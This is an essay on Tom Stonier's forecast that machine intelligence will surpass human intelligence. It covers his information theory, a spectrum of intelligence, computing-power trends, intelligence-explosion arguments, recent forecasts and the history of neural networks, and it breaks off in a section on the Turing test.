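# Tom Stonier's forecast that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence

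## Tom Stonier and the theory behind the forecast

Tom Stonier (1927–1999) was a German-born biologist and writer on technology who argued, from 1984 on, that computers would become more intelligent than people. He usually used the term "machine intelligence" for what is now called artificial intelligence, and he ranked its arrival with the origin of life. He also predicted how machines would surpass people and what would happen to people afterward. He based the forecast on his own theory, in which information is a physical ingredient of the universe and intelligence comes in degrees, with people somewhere along a scale that begins well below animals.

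Stonier was born in Hamburg to a German-Jewish father and a French mother, and was twelve when the family fled to New York in 1939. According to *Tom Stonier*, Goodman's (1999) obituary in the *Guardian*, he earned a biology degree at Drew University and a doctorate at Yale in 1955, then held a research post at Rockefeller University before joining the biology faculty of Manhattan College in 1962. In 1961 he reported to the New York Academy of Sciences on the biological and environmental effects that a 20-megaton bomb would have if dropped on Manhattan. He expanded the report into his first book, *Nuclear Disaster* (1964), which won attention around the world and led him into peace studies.

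In 1973 Stonier moved to Britain to join the University of Bradford. Goodman credits him with founding the school of peace studies there, though another professor, Adam Curle, brought him in as a visiting professor soon after the department opened. Two years later Stonier became the first holder of Bradford's chair in science and society. He campaigned to put computers into classrooms, and in 1985 he and Dave Catlin founded Valiant Technology, a London company that designed small programmable robots for schools. He came to computers from biology and wrote about them as the latest stage in a long evolution.

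Stonier made the forecast in four texts. *Thinking about thinking machines* (Stonier, 1984), published in the magazine *Creative Computing*, compared the computer with four earlier upheavals, from the Industrial Revolution back to the beginning of life, and concluded that people had started to build machines more intelligent than themselves. "Machine intelligence and the long-term future of the human species" (1988) appeared in the journal *AI & Society*. The fullest statement is the 221-page book *Beyond Information: The Natural History of Intelligence* (1992). It builds up to a chapter on the future of machine intelligence, whose first section is headed "Why Computers will Become Smarter than People". Stonier used the same heading in *Information and Meaning* (1997). These two books are the second and third volumes of a trilogy. The first, *Information and the Internal Structure of the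 Universe* (1990), contains the physics.

### Information as organisation

In the 1984 essay Stonier already treated thinking as the manipulation of information, and life as a way of organising matter and energy, but he did not define information or organisation until the trilogy. In *Information Physics*, a chapter of the first volume, Stonier (1990) began from the claim that information exists whether or not anyone perceives or understands it, and that it need not mean anything. In *Towards a new theory of information*, Stonier (1991) called it "a basic property of the universe", with the same physical reality as matter and energy. In his account, any system that shows organisation contains information. *Living beings as informed systems* (2006) paraphrases his definition of information as the capacity to organise a system or to keep it organised.

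Stonier held that information exists in the world, not just in the heads of people who read and listen. *Objektivistički pristup informaciji Toma Stoniera* (Janus, 2017), a Croatian master's thesis on the theory, picks out two of his arguments for this. Telephone and radio engineers handle information in physical form every day, and DNA has been passing on instructions for building cells for billions of years, since long before brains existed. Stonier also contrasted information with heat. Adding energy to a collection of molecules makes them move faster and with less order, whereas information holds particles in fixed patterns. Janus reports that Stonier drew matter, energy and information as the corners of a triangle, in which matter and energy together give heat, and matter and information together give structure.

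This differs from what communication engineers call information. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded their theory in 1948, measured the choice available among possible messages. For messages with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, his measure is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. As *On Entropy, Information, and Conservation of Information* explains, H is highest when all messages are equally likely and lowest when one is almost certain. The more we already know about a system, the less information it has in this sense.

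A grain of salt shows how much the two ideas differ. Sodium and chloride ions alternate along a row of eight sites in the crystal, so anyone who knows the first ion knows the other seven, and on Shannon's measure those seven add 0 bits. If the salt is dissolved and either ion is equally likely to be at any site, the same seven sites carry 7 bits. For Stonier, the crystal is rich in information because it is organised, and dissolving it destroys some of that information. The two measures share a name but move in opposite directions in a case like this, and neither refutes the other.

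Stonier held that a change in a system's entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, measures the change in its information, at a rate of about 10²³ bits for every joule per kelvin. The figure comes from Boltzmann's constant k, which is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin and relates entropy to the number of ways a system's particles can be arranged. A choice between two equally likely arrangements is one bit, and corresponds to an entropy of k ln 2, or roughly 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Stonier's rate is the reciprocal of that value. He described it as a conversion between energy and information, which is a little loose, since a joule per kelvin is a unit of entropy and the equation gives an amount of energy only at a specified temperature.

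The number was already known, as Pedro Marijuan, a fellow member of a mailing list on the foundations of information science, suggested when he commented on the 1997 book. He said it seemed to match a known figure for the minimum energy that molecular computing must use per bit. Stonier (1997), in a reply titled *Information and Meaning*, answered that he had reached it independently in the late 1980s and that his version showed the relationship more clearly. Marijuan's arithmetic was right. The known figure is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature, and dividing it by T gives Stonier's number. Stonier added the interpretation that the bits belong to the crystal itself, whether or not anyone is uncertain about how its ions are arranged.

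Many philosophers of science would resist the claim that information is a basic property of the universe. *A Deflationary Account of Information in Terms of Probability* defends the view that "information" may be no more than a construct of our own knowledge. On this account, a printed letter is a physical thing with certain statistical properties, and calling it information is only our way of describing it. The dispute continues, but the forecast doesn't depend on it. Stonier made the forecast in 1984 without any physics of information, and a machine could outthink people whether or not information is a basic property of the universe. His account of intelligence matters much more to the forecast.

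### The spectrum of intelligence

The publisher's summary of *Beyond Information* lists "intelligence as the inevitable product of an advanced information system" among the book's topics. Stonier gave his basic definition of intelligence in the opening chapter, on pages that the index also lists under the environment, survivability and reproducibility. Under this definition, a system is intelligent if it uses information about its surroundings to control them, to survive and to reproduce. The system doesn't need a brain, and it can have more or less intelligence depending on how well it does these things.

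The book follows the resulting scale. At the bottom is what Stonier called "proto-intelligence", the behaviour of systems that process information but are not quite intelligent. The index lists crystals under this part of the scale. Stonier discusses plants when considering whether intelligent behaviour needs a nervous system. His examples are the Venus flytrap and the touch-me-not, which move when touched but have no nerves. Chapters on micro-organisms, ants, honey bees and dolphins lead to human societies and then to machines.

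Much of this sequence is about collective intelligence, the problem-solving ability that belongs to a group more than to any one member. The beehive is the standard example. Janus recounts how Stonier used it: a single bee is a modest information system that could never do what the hive does, but when many bees communicate, the hive's capacity grows far beyond that of any one bee. Stonier also applied the idea to people, in a case study of the technology of China and Europe. Readers meet intelligence without brains and intelligence spread over thousands of bodies before they reach machines, which makes machine intelligence a smaller step to accept. From the start, Stonier also treated machine intelligence as something that emerges within human society.

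The household thermostat is the easiest example of what it means to put a machine on the scale. In *Machine and Electronic Intelligence*, the seventh chapter of *Information and Meaning*, Stonier (1997) started with the thermostat and the flyball governor, a pair of spinning weights that slows a steam engine when it runs too fast. He wanted to examine the transition from such devices to systems "which might be considered intelligent".

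Suppose someone sets the thermostat to 20 degrees. When the room cools to 19, a metal strip bends and closes a contact, which turns the boiler on. As the room warms up, the strip straightens and the boiler turns off. The thermostat takes in information about its surroundings, compares it with a target, acts on the surroundings and registers the result. It therefore uses information to control its environment, which is enough to place it on the scale. It ranks very low because it responds to one variable in only two ways, somebody else chose its target, and it doesn't learn from experience.

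The next section of the chapter is headed "Can a House Learn?" A slightly more advanced house might record when its occupants came home and begin warming the rooms half an hour earlier. It would take in more information and change its behaviour in response. As such abilities increase, the word "intelligent" eventually stops sounding odd. It is hard to say exactly when, but on Stonier's view this doesn't much matter, because there is no point at which a machine would need some further ingredient.

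The theory's main contribution to the forecast is the idea that intelligence varies by degree. If a flytrap, a bee and a person are all on one scale, a machine could in principle be anywhere on it, including above people. But the theory doesn't show that machines will ever surpass people, and for that Stonier needed separate arguments about how computers improve.

### Can such a scale be tested?

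The main objection to a definition this broad is that it makes "more intelligent than people" very hard to check. Bacteria reproduce far faster than we do and will probably outlast us. A computer program may be better at arithmetic than any accountant and still be unable to keep its own power supply on. If intelligence combines control, survival and reproduction, with no rule for weighing one against another, then the same machine may count as above or below us depending on who does the weighing. This is a weakness in the forecast because it makes the forecast difficult to prove wrong.

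Stonier's measure of information doesn't help here. When a litre of water freezes, its entropy falls by about 1,200 joules per kelvin, which adds about 10²⁶ bits of information at Stonier's conversion rate, yet nobody would call the ice more intelligent than the water. The bits measure how ordered a thing is, but not what it can do with that order.

Stonier's texts offer only partial answers, and the best is in the oldest, from 1984. He admitted there that many of the operations computers could carry out reflected only a single capacity. But he pointed to mathematics as a field where machines had already surpassed people, and he expected computers to cover all the other mental faculties similarly, up to and including complex questions of economics, human relations and emotion. Read this way, the forecast can be tested by taking the mental tasks people perform, one at a time, and asking whether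 a machine does them better. This test leaves out the lower half of the spectrum. Flytraps and thermostats may show that machines can count as intelligent, but they play no part in the comparison with people.

Another defence is that the theory needs more time. In *Definition of information*, a message to the same mailing list, Stonier compared information with energy, a concept only a few centuries old. Scientists did not understand that one form of energy could turn into another, or know how to write the equations, until the middle of the nineteenth century. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the concept of energy became established because those equations worked, and there is nothing comparable yet for intelligence in Stonier's sense.

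Others have since tried to fill the gap, which suggests that Stonier was not alone in taking the broad view. Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, built a framework centred on solving and planning that is meant to apply to physics, biology, humans and AI, but conceded that both a theory of intelligence and a way to quantify it "have proved elusive". Chis Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, also begin with single cells, but they propose measuring how efficiently a living system searches through the possible solutions to a problem. They apply this measure to one kind of problem at a time. Their approach is close to the testable reading of Stonier, and like that reading it yields many separate comparisons and no overall ranking.

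Marijuan had a related worry about the method of *Information and Meaning*. He welcomed the attempt to connect physics and biology with social life, and he liked the comparison of thought with a cell's metabolism. But he found that intelligence and several other key notions were "not always very clearly established", that the book used very little neuroscience, and that Stonier too often argued by analogy. He called the result a rather premature synthesis. Stonier admitted the gaps in his reading, and quoted the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who said that somebody has to attempt a synthesis even at the risk of looking foolish. He defended his use of analogy, writing that many profound insights had come from carrying an idea from one field into another.

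He was surely right about where insights come from. But an analogy can suggest a hypothesis without supporting it, and this matters for the forecast because Stonier's comparison between thinking machines and the first living molecules is also an analogy. Some of his colleagues rejected the theory but still valued the books. In *It is with great regret*, a letter of condolence to Stonier's family, the Danish scholar Søren Brier (1999) recalled that he and Stonier had "disagreed very much scientifically", but added that he still used Stonier's books.

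## The claim that machines will surpass people, and when

Stonier arranged the 1984 essay as four comparisons, each with an older and larger upheaval than the last. He began with the Industrial Revolution. The steam engine extended human muscle, so one man with an engine could do work beyond human strength, and the computer similarly lets people do superhuman calculations. Steam had moved Western economies from farming to industry, and he expected computers to move them from industry to information.

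Stonier compared the computer to the Neolithic Revolution, when farming changed where people lived because someone had to stay and tend the crops. He thought the computer would change life as deeply because, unlike the steam engine, it enters the home. Adults would work there by telephone, fax and satellite link. Children would learn reading, writing and arithmetic there, and primary schools would turn to sport, field trips and social skills. This led him to his third comparison, with the first hominids to use weapons, whose new behaviour set them apart from other primates. He expected children raised with good software to differ from everyone else almost enough to count as a new subspecies, *Homo sapiens cerebrus*. Forty-two years later, many office workers spend part of the week at home, but primary schools still teach children to read, and children raised with software have not become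 a new subspecies.

Stonier predicts that machines will overtake people only in his fourth comparison, with the beginning of life. The other three concern what people do with computers, so a reader could reject them and still accept the forecast. He argued for it briefly. Computers were already ahead in mathematics, and he expected that lead to spread to the other mental faculties as people learned how the mind handles information. Computers were also helping to design their successors, and he expected them to need less and less human help. He called the process irreversible and the result a blow to our ego, at least as bad as learning that the earth is not the centre of the universe.

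### The comparison with the origin of life

In 1984 Stonier asked whether thinking machines, arising inside human society, might matter as much as the self-copying molecules that began life in the primordial soup. In 1992 he made the claim outright in the preamble to *Beyond Information*, calling machine intelligence the most important development on the planet since life began. He wrote that it had already started "irreversible processes which will lead to an evolutionary discontinuity", meaning a step in evolution that produces a new kind of organisation. Life had been a new way of organising matter and energy, and "pure" intelligence would be a new way of organising matter, energy and life.

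This comparison likens human society to the soup and machine intelligence to the molecules in it. The computers of Stonier's day therefore correspond to loose molecules, not to the first living cells, so the new kind of organisation could take a very long time to arrive.

The comparison is weakest on replication. A self-copying molecule needs only raw materials, and once its copies vary, natural selection improves them. No computer in 1992 could build another computer, and none can today without people to mine the materials and run the chip factories and power stations. Stonier evidently knew that this mattered. The chapter on the future of machine intelligence closes with a section on self-replicating robot factories and the origin of life, and the 1997 book has an appendix on how such a factory might evolve. Nobody has built one, and as long as computers depend on people to make them, people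 can stop. The comparison with life therefore doesn't by itself show that the process is irreversible.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, gave a better reason to think that nobody will stop. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a government that forbids it only lets someone else get there first. This argument depends on human rivalry, so it would fail if the rivals could agree to stop and check on one another.

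### From one task to all of them

Stonier infers from computers' superiority in mathematics that they will surpass people in everything else, but his own example of the steam engine shows that the inference isn't valid as it stands. Engines had been stronger than human muscle for two centuries, and engineers kept improving them, but that strength never gave a steam engine the dexterity to thread a needle. Skill at calculation might likewise not have brought other faculties with it. Computers overtook people at calculation first because mathematicians had already reduced it to written rules, which nobody had managed to do for the remaining faculties. Stonier was aware of the problem by 1992 at the latest. The index to *Beyond Information* has an entry for the computer "as idiot savant", on a page in the section about why computers will become smarter than people.

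Unlike a steam engine, which turns a shaft, a computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write as a program, so the same machine can do accounts and play chess. If thinking is the manipulation of information, as Stonier held, then every mental faculty is some sort of procedure, and a computer could in principle have them all.

Vinge mentioned two well-known critics of this view, Roger Penrose and John Searle. Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argued that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything an algorithm can do. Searle, a philosopher, argued that a machine can manipulate symbols correctly without understanding them. The forecast could come true even if Searle is right, because a machine that does every mental task better than people has surpassed them in the testable sense, whether or not it understands anything. Penrose's argument does conflict with the forecast, but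 it has become harder to defend since AI systems began to prove famous open conjectures in 2026.

A computer that could run any procedure is of no use until somebody finds the procedures. Stonier expected them to come from the study of the mind, and in an e-mail of December 1997 he wrote that within another decade "we will have a very good understanding of how the brain works". We did not have that understanding by 2007. Neuroscientists published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024. That brain has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

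Stonier was wrong about how soon we would understand the brain, but machines improved anyway, and his conclusion turned out not to depend on that understanding. In the 1984 essay he had compared doubters to someone who looks at an aeroplane in 1910 and declares that it will never reach the moon. No aeroplane ever has, but rockets, which work on a different principle, have. Computers also advanced by a different method, with most of the recent progress coming from neural networks, systems that learn their own procedures from examples.

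### Computing power

Steady improvement, the other half of the inference, is easier to measure. Goodman's obituary says computer power grows tenfold every six or seven years, which means it doubles every 1.8 to 2.1 years and grows a thousandfold in 18 to 21. At that rate, it would increase by a factor of about 70,000 to 460,000 between 1992 and 2026. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave nearly the same figure in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century.

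The largest computers did better than this. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations. The leader on the first list, in June 1993, was a CM-5 at Los Alamos, which performed 59.7 billion operations a second. In November 2025 it was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which performed about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Speed therefore increased 30 million times in 32 years, or tenfold every 4.3 years.

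Bigger budgets explain only a little of the growth in computing speed. In the late 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that the US government had ordered a machine capable of three trillion operations a second for $94 million. El Capitan cost about $600 million, roughly six times as much, and is about 600,000 times as fast. Bostrom also pointed out that the trend must eventually end, because physics limits how densely matter can store and process information. The speed of single processors levelled off in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers kept increasing overall computing power by running many processors at once.

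None of this measures how intelligent the machines are. El Capitan's score measures how fast it solves equations, and would be the same if nobody had ever written an AI program for it. AI researchers also got almost none of the growth for a long time. Moravec estimated in *AI's Sudden Boil* that the power available to a single AI program stayed near one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990. Computers became cheaper over those decades, and researchers used many more of them without getting more power for each program. After 1990 the power doubled every year, reaching a billion instructions per second in 2000. Stonier wrote the 1984 essay near the end of the flat period, when the trend he relied on was real but had hardly affected AI research. Chess was the exception. Because the game was prestigious, large companies lent their best machines and researchers built special hardware,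 so progress in chess is a poor guide to how quickly other abilities would follow.

Nobody knew how much computing power a thinking machine would need. Vinge described a workshop on how to build one, held in August 1992 by Thinking Machines, the maker of the CM-5. Some participants believed that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people supposed. If so, the machines might be ten billion times too weak.

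If the first group was right, the fastest supercomputer matched the brain in about 2004, when no program could hold a sensible conversation for long. El Capitan is still a few hundred times less powerful than the brain if the third group was right, yet AI programs on other machines already do much skilled intellectual work. Neither result suggests that anyone could have predicted the date from a graph of computer speed. Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software, and thought self-aware machines would come only after hardware was well beyond the brain's.

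### Computers that design computers

In the 1984 essay, Stonier remarked that no steam engine ever designed another steam engine. The idea behind this remark was about twenty years old. The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind.

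Good also answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make people in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that engineers who could build one could also build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money.

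Good's argument starts with a machine that is already better than people at everything, which by definition includes design. The difficulty is building the first such machine. Stonier started with computers that gave engineers some help, and he expected that help to grow. His version only requires machines to become good at designing computers, which is much easier to check than whether they are good at everything.

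Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Suppose the first takes two years. If every later round takes half as long as the one before, the infinite series takes a total of four years. If every round takes two years, progress is steady. If each takes longer than the last because the easy improvements have already been made, progress slows down. Stonier gave no reason to expect one of these outcomes over the others.

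There is now some evidence for this forecast. AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do more and more of the research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with its early 2025 estimate of about seven months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

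We would expect the doubling time to shorten if AI were speeding up its own development, but also if companies were simply spending much more on computers and researchers, which they are. We can't separate the two causes using the time horizon. The tasks are mostly in software, and the longest horizons come from tasks whose answers can be checked. If a model succeeds half the time at a 27-hour job, someone, or something, still has to check which attempts succeeded. Still, this part of the 1984 essay has aged best. Computers have gone from helping engineers lay out circuits to doing much of the work on their successors, though they still depend on human industry for "replication", the word Stonier used.

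### Decades, centuries or millennia

Stonier left the timing open. He wrote in an essay that machines would go far beyond human capabilities over the next few "decades, centuries, or if need be, millenia". In *Beyond Information*, the section on why computers will become smarter than people comes just before one headed "Why Human Intelligence will Remain Ahead of Machine Intelligence for Some Time".

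Others made riskier forecasts. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge specified that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Bostrom argued for the first third of the twenty-first century. Neither period has ended, and Vinge's has four years left.

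It was clear by 2001 that Good's forecast had failed, whereas Stonier's allows so much time that it could not fail within the lifetime of anyone who read it. His caution was reasonable, because he thought the outcome depended on understanding the mind and could hardly have known how long that would take. But his readers could learn almost nothing from the forecast about whether to prepare for thinking machines themselves or leave the matter to their remote descendants.

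Present-day forecasters still disagree, though over a much narrower range. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is close to the task-by-task test of Stonier's forecast. The institute told the panel to assume that it would happen this century, which rules out most of the centuries and all of the millennia that Stonier allowed for. The median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of prediction, answered 2047.

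The panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's results in mathematics, and similar forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. These errors are a reason to put more weight on dates before 2050, though errors over eighteen months don't necessarily carry over to a forecast that runs for decades.

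The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved a long way in that direction in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), where he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. Stonier made the same inference from calculation in 1984, and Patel's argument has the same gap, since a computer can check a proof much more easily than a judgement about economics or human relations. In a debate that Patel hosted two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. That date is 56 years after Stonier's essay, and even the expert panel's date of 2050 is only 66 years after it.

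## The route to smarter machines, and how far it has led

When Stonier's *Beyond Information* came out in 1992, many of the AI programs in practical use were expert systems, which apply rules that programmers write after questioning specialists. According to the publisher's summary, such systems could help people avoid failures like the Chernobyl meltdown by leaving less room for human error. For the more distant future, Stonier emphasized neural networks, which learn from examples. That was a good choice, though engineers later made these networks work without most of the brain science in the book.

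### Logic and the brain

The seventh chapter, on computers and the human brain, opens with a critique of logic, and the index lists common sense, wisdom and the scientific method for the same pages. A machine can use logic to draw conclusions from premises, but somebody has to supply the premises, and most of what people know about everyday life has never been written down. A program that contains the rules "birds fly" and "penguins are birds" will conclude that penguins fly. Its programmer can add exceptions for penguins, ostriches, chicks and birds with broken wings, but will never finish. Douglas Lenat, whose program EURISKO is in the book's index, began writing out common sense for a system named Cyc in 1984. By 2017 Cyc held more than 20 million rules and facts but still lacked the common sense of a child.

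The chapter then compares the brain with the classical computer, a design that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. A classical computer keeps its program and data in a memory, and a processor fetches instructions from there one at a time. In the brain, the same network of neurons both processes information and stores memories, which are held largely in the strength of the connections between neurons, and the neurons all work at once. A neuron is extremely slow by electronic standards, firing a few hundred times a second at most. But the brain keeps working as neurons die, whereas one wrong instruction can stop a program.

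Stonier gave the chapter's longest section to "neural Darwinism", a theory by the American biologist Gerald Edelman, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on antibodies. The body makes a huge variety of antibodies before it meets a germ, and the cells whose antibodies fit the germ then multiply. Edelman proposed that brains develop in a similar way. Neurons in the embryo form many varied groups, partly at random. Experience then strengthens the connections that prove useful, while others weaken. The surviving groups exchange signals, which lets the brain connect, for instance, the look of a cup with its feel.

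Stonier still relied on Edelman in *Information and Meaning*, although Marijuan noticed that the reference list left Edelman out. In his reply, Stonier said that he had picked the models of the brain "whose cogency appeals to me". By then he also wanted to describe what the brain does as "semantic metabolism" instead of information processing, comparing it to the way a cell takes in and transforms molecules. This fits awkwardly with his 1984 argument, which relied on the idea that thinking is the manipulation of information. A computer can simulate a metabolism too, so the new description doesn't contradict the forecast, but it makes the brain a less obvious model for a computer.

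The chapter also covers Danny Hillis's Connection Machine, an attempt to build a computer more like the brain. The first model, from the mid-1980s, had 65,536 very simple processors working at the same time, each with a little memory of its own. Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, went bankrupt in 1994, but his approach has been much more successful. Engineers now train neural networks on graphics chips, which also contain thousands of small processors working in parallel.

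### How a neural network learns

The index lists the thermostat on five consecutive pages of the section on neural networks, so Stonier evidently used it as an example there. To take a similar example, suppose a single artificial neuron controls a boiler. Its "cold" input is 1 when the weather is cold and 0 when it isn't, and its "home" input is 1 when somebody is in and 0 when the house is empty. The neuron multiplies each input by a number, called its weight, and adds the results. If the total is above 1, the boiler goes on.

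The family wants heat only when the weather is cold and somebody is home. The weights start at the wrong values, 1.2 for "cold" and 0 for "home". If the boiler is on when it should be off, the system subtracts 0.4 from the weight of every input that was 1, and if the boiler is off when it should be on, the system adds 0.4 to those weights.

| Situation | Total | Boiler | Family wants | Weights afterwards (cold, home) |
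|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, house empty | 1.2 | On | Off | 0.8, 0 |
| Cold, somebody home | 0.8 | Off | On | 1.2, 0.4 |
| Cold, house empty | 1.2 | On | Off | 0.8, 0.4 |
| Cold, somebody home | 1.2 | On | On | 0.8, 0.4 |

After three corrections the neuron gets every case right, including the warm days it has not encountered, for which the total is at most 0.4. An expert system could do the same job with one rule: if it is cold and somebody is home, turn on the boiler. The rule works at once and anyone can read it. But if the family buys a parrot and wants heat on every cold day, a programmer has to rewrite the rule. The neuron makes one mistake, on the next cold day when nobody is home, and the correction raises the weight of "cold" to 1.2. From then on the boiler runs whenever it is cold.

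This hardly matters with two inputs, but it matters a great deal for recognising a face in a million dots of colour, because nobody knows how to write the rule, while examples are plentiful. Rules can do very well where specialists can state what they know. MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s that Stonier also covered, used several hundred rules to choose drugs for serious infections. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu and colleagues (1979) asked outside specialists to judge treatments for meningitis without knowing who had chosen them. The specialists accepted 65% of MYCIN's choices, and between 42.5% and 62.5% of the choices made by each of five medical-school experts.

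A single neuron can't learn everything. For example, a landing light with a switch at each end of the stairs should be on when exactly one switch is up. Each switch alone must push the total above 1, so both weights must be greater than 1. But when both switches are up, the total must not exceed 1, which is impossible. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed such limits in *Perceptrons* (1969), and interest in neural networks fell for years afterwards. Networks with extra layers of neurons between input and output can solve the problem, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a practical way to train them. The method, backpropagation, works backward from an error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, then changes every weight slightly.

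In 1992 such networks had only modest uses. Stonier covered one called PAPNET, which searched cervical smears for abnormal cells. The turning point came twenty years later, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with 60 million weights in a contest to name the objects in photographs. It was allowed five guesses per picture, and all five were wrong 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Today's chatbots are much larger networks that first learn to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text already contains the right answer.

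Like Stonier, Bostrom expected software to come from learning, and he looked to "bottom-up approaches like the one used by biological brains". Both were right about the general direction, but learning by backpropagation only loosely resembles what the brain does. Backpropagation needs a calculated error for every weight, and Edelman's neural Darwinism has no equivalent because it relies on selection among existing connections.

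### The machines that were left behind

Stonier's sixth chapter surveys many other candidates. The Japanese government started its fifth-generation project in 1982 to build parallel computers that would reason by logic, and wound it down in the year the book appeared, after little commercial success. The project depended on the view of intelligence that Stonier criticised in his next chapter. Cryogenic computers were supposed to gain speed from superconducting switches, which work close to absolute zero and waste very little energy. IBM gave up its main attempt in 1983, though related components are now central to many quantum computers. Optical computers would calculate with light. Light now carries data between the machines in a data centre, but ordinary transistors still do nearly all the arithmetic.

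The chapter ends with computer viruses, under the heading "True Artificial Intelligence". The heading makes some sense because viruses survive and reproduce, as Stonier's definition of intelligence requires, and MYCIN could do neither. But MYCIN could choose a drug for meningitis, which a virus can't do. This is another reason to judge the forecast by mental tasks rather than by survival.

### Why computers would pull ahead, and why people would stay ahead for a while

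Stonier's section on why computers will become smarter than people takes up about three pages in 1992 and one in 1997. Its subjects in the 1992 index include supercomputers, memory chips, expert systems, chess and collective intelligence. The same pages mention the steam engine and robot factories, so he seems to have repeated his earlier point that computers, unlike engines, help to make their successors. Together these subjects suggest he argued that computers that each excel at one thing will gain more memory and skills until little remains that only people can do.

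A later section, "Combination and Recombination", suggests how he thought separate skills might join up. The index places collective intelligence in that section, along with cells with and without a nucleus. Biologists believe that complex cells arose when one simple cell took in another and the two went on living together. Presumably Stonier expected machines to combine in a similar way. This has happened only in part. Chatbots use calculators, search engines and other programs, but their breadth comes mainly from training one network on text about almost everything.

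In a separate section, Stonier gave reasons why people would stay ahead for some time. The index lists its subjects as education, theories of learning, sleep, dreaming, senility and Alzheimer's disease, so he probably expected better teaching and medicine to raise human intelligence while machines caught up. He certainly expected this of teaching in 1984, when he predicted that children who wrote their own programs would learn precision, logic and orderly problem-solving, and that computers would make learning fun again. Goodman recalls that Stonier saw computers as liberators of human talents and thought education should become every society's most important investment. The 1997 book has no section on why people would stay ahead.

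Computers can help people perform better, but it is less clear that they make people more intelligent. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues divided nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey into three groups for maths practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those with only their books and notes, but 17% worse in a later exam without the chatbot. Students whose chatbot gave hints prepared by teachers did 127% better in practice and about as well as the book group in the exam. Stonier's prediction was about children's own intelligence, and even the chatbot with teachers' hints produced no measurable gain in the exam taken without it. However, the experiment covered only a few lessons, so it doesn't show the effects of a whole childhood with computers.

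### Chess

The 1992 section on why computers would pull ahead mentions Deep Thought, a chess machine that graduate students built at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1988 it beat Bent Larsen, becoming the first computer to defeat a grandmaster in a tournament. The following year the world champion, Garry Kasparov, won both games of a match against it. IBM hired members of the team, who built Deep Blue. That machine lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. *Information and Meaning*, published the same year, has a section on both machines.

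Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. In *When will computer hardware*, Moravec equated its specialised chips with a general-purpose computer running 3 trillion instructions a second. He estimated the whole brain's power at 100 trillion instructions a second by scaling up from the retina. The retina processes about ten images a second, each of a million points, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per point, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If these estimates are right, Deep Blue beat the best human player with about 3% of a brain's computing power, because it used all of that power on chess.

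Deep Blue's victory supported Stonier's forecast but not his route to it. Engineers and grandmasters had chosen most of what Deep Blue looked for in a position, so it belonged with the expert systems. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced AlphaZero, a neural network that started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. In 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, it won 28 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, so the network had learned which moves were worth examining.

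### The Turing test

Stonier also discussed the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling them apart correctly after five minutes.

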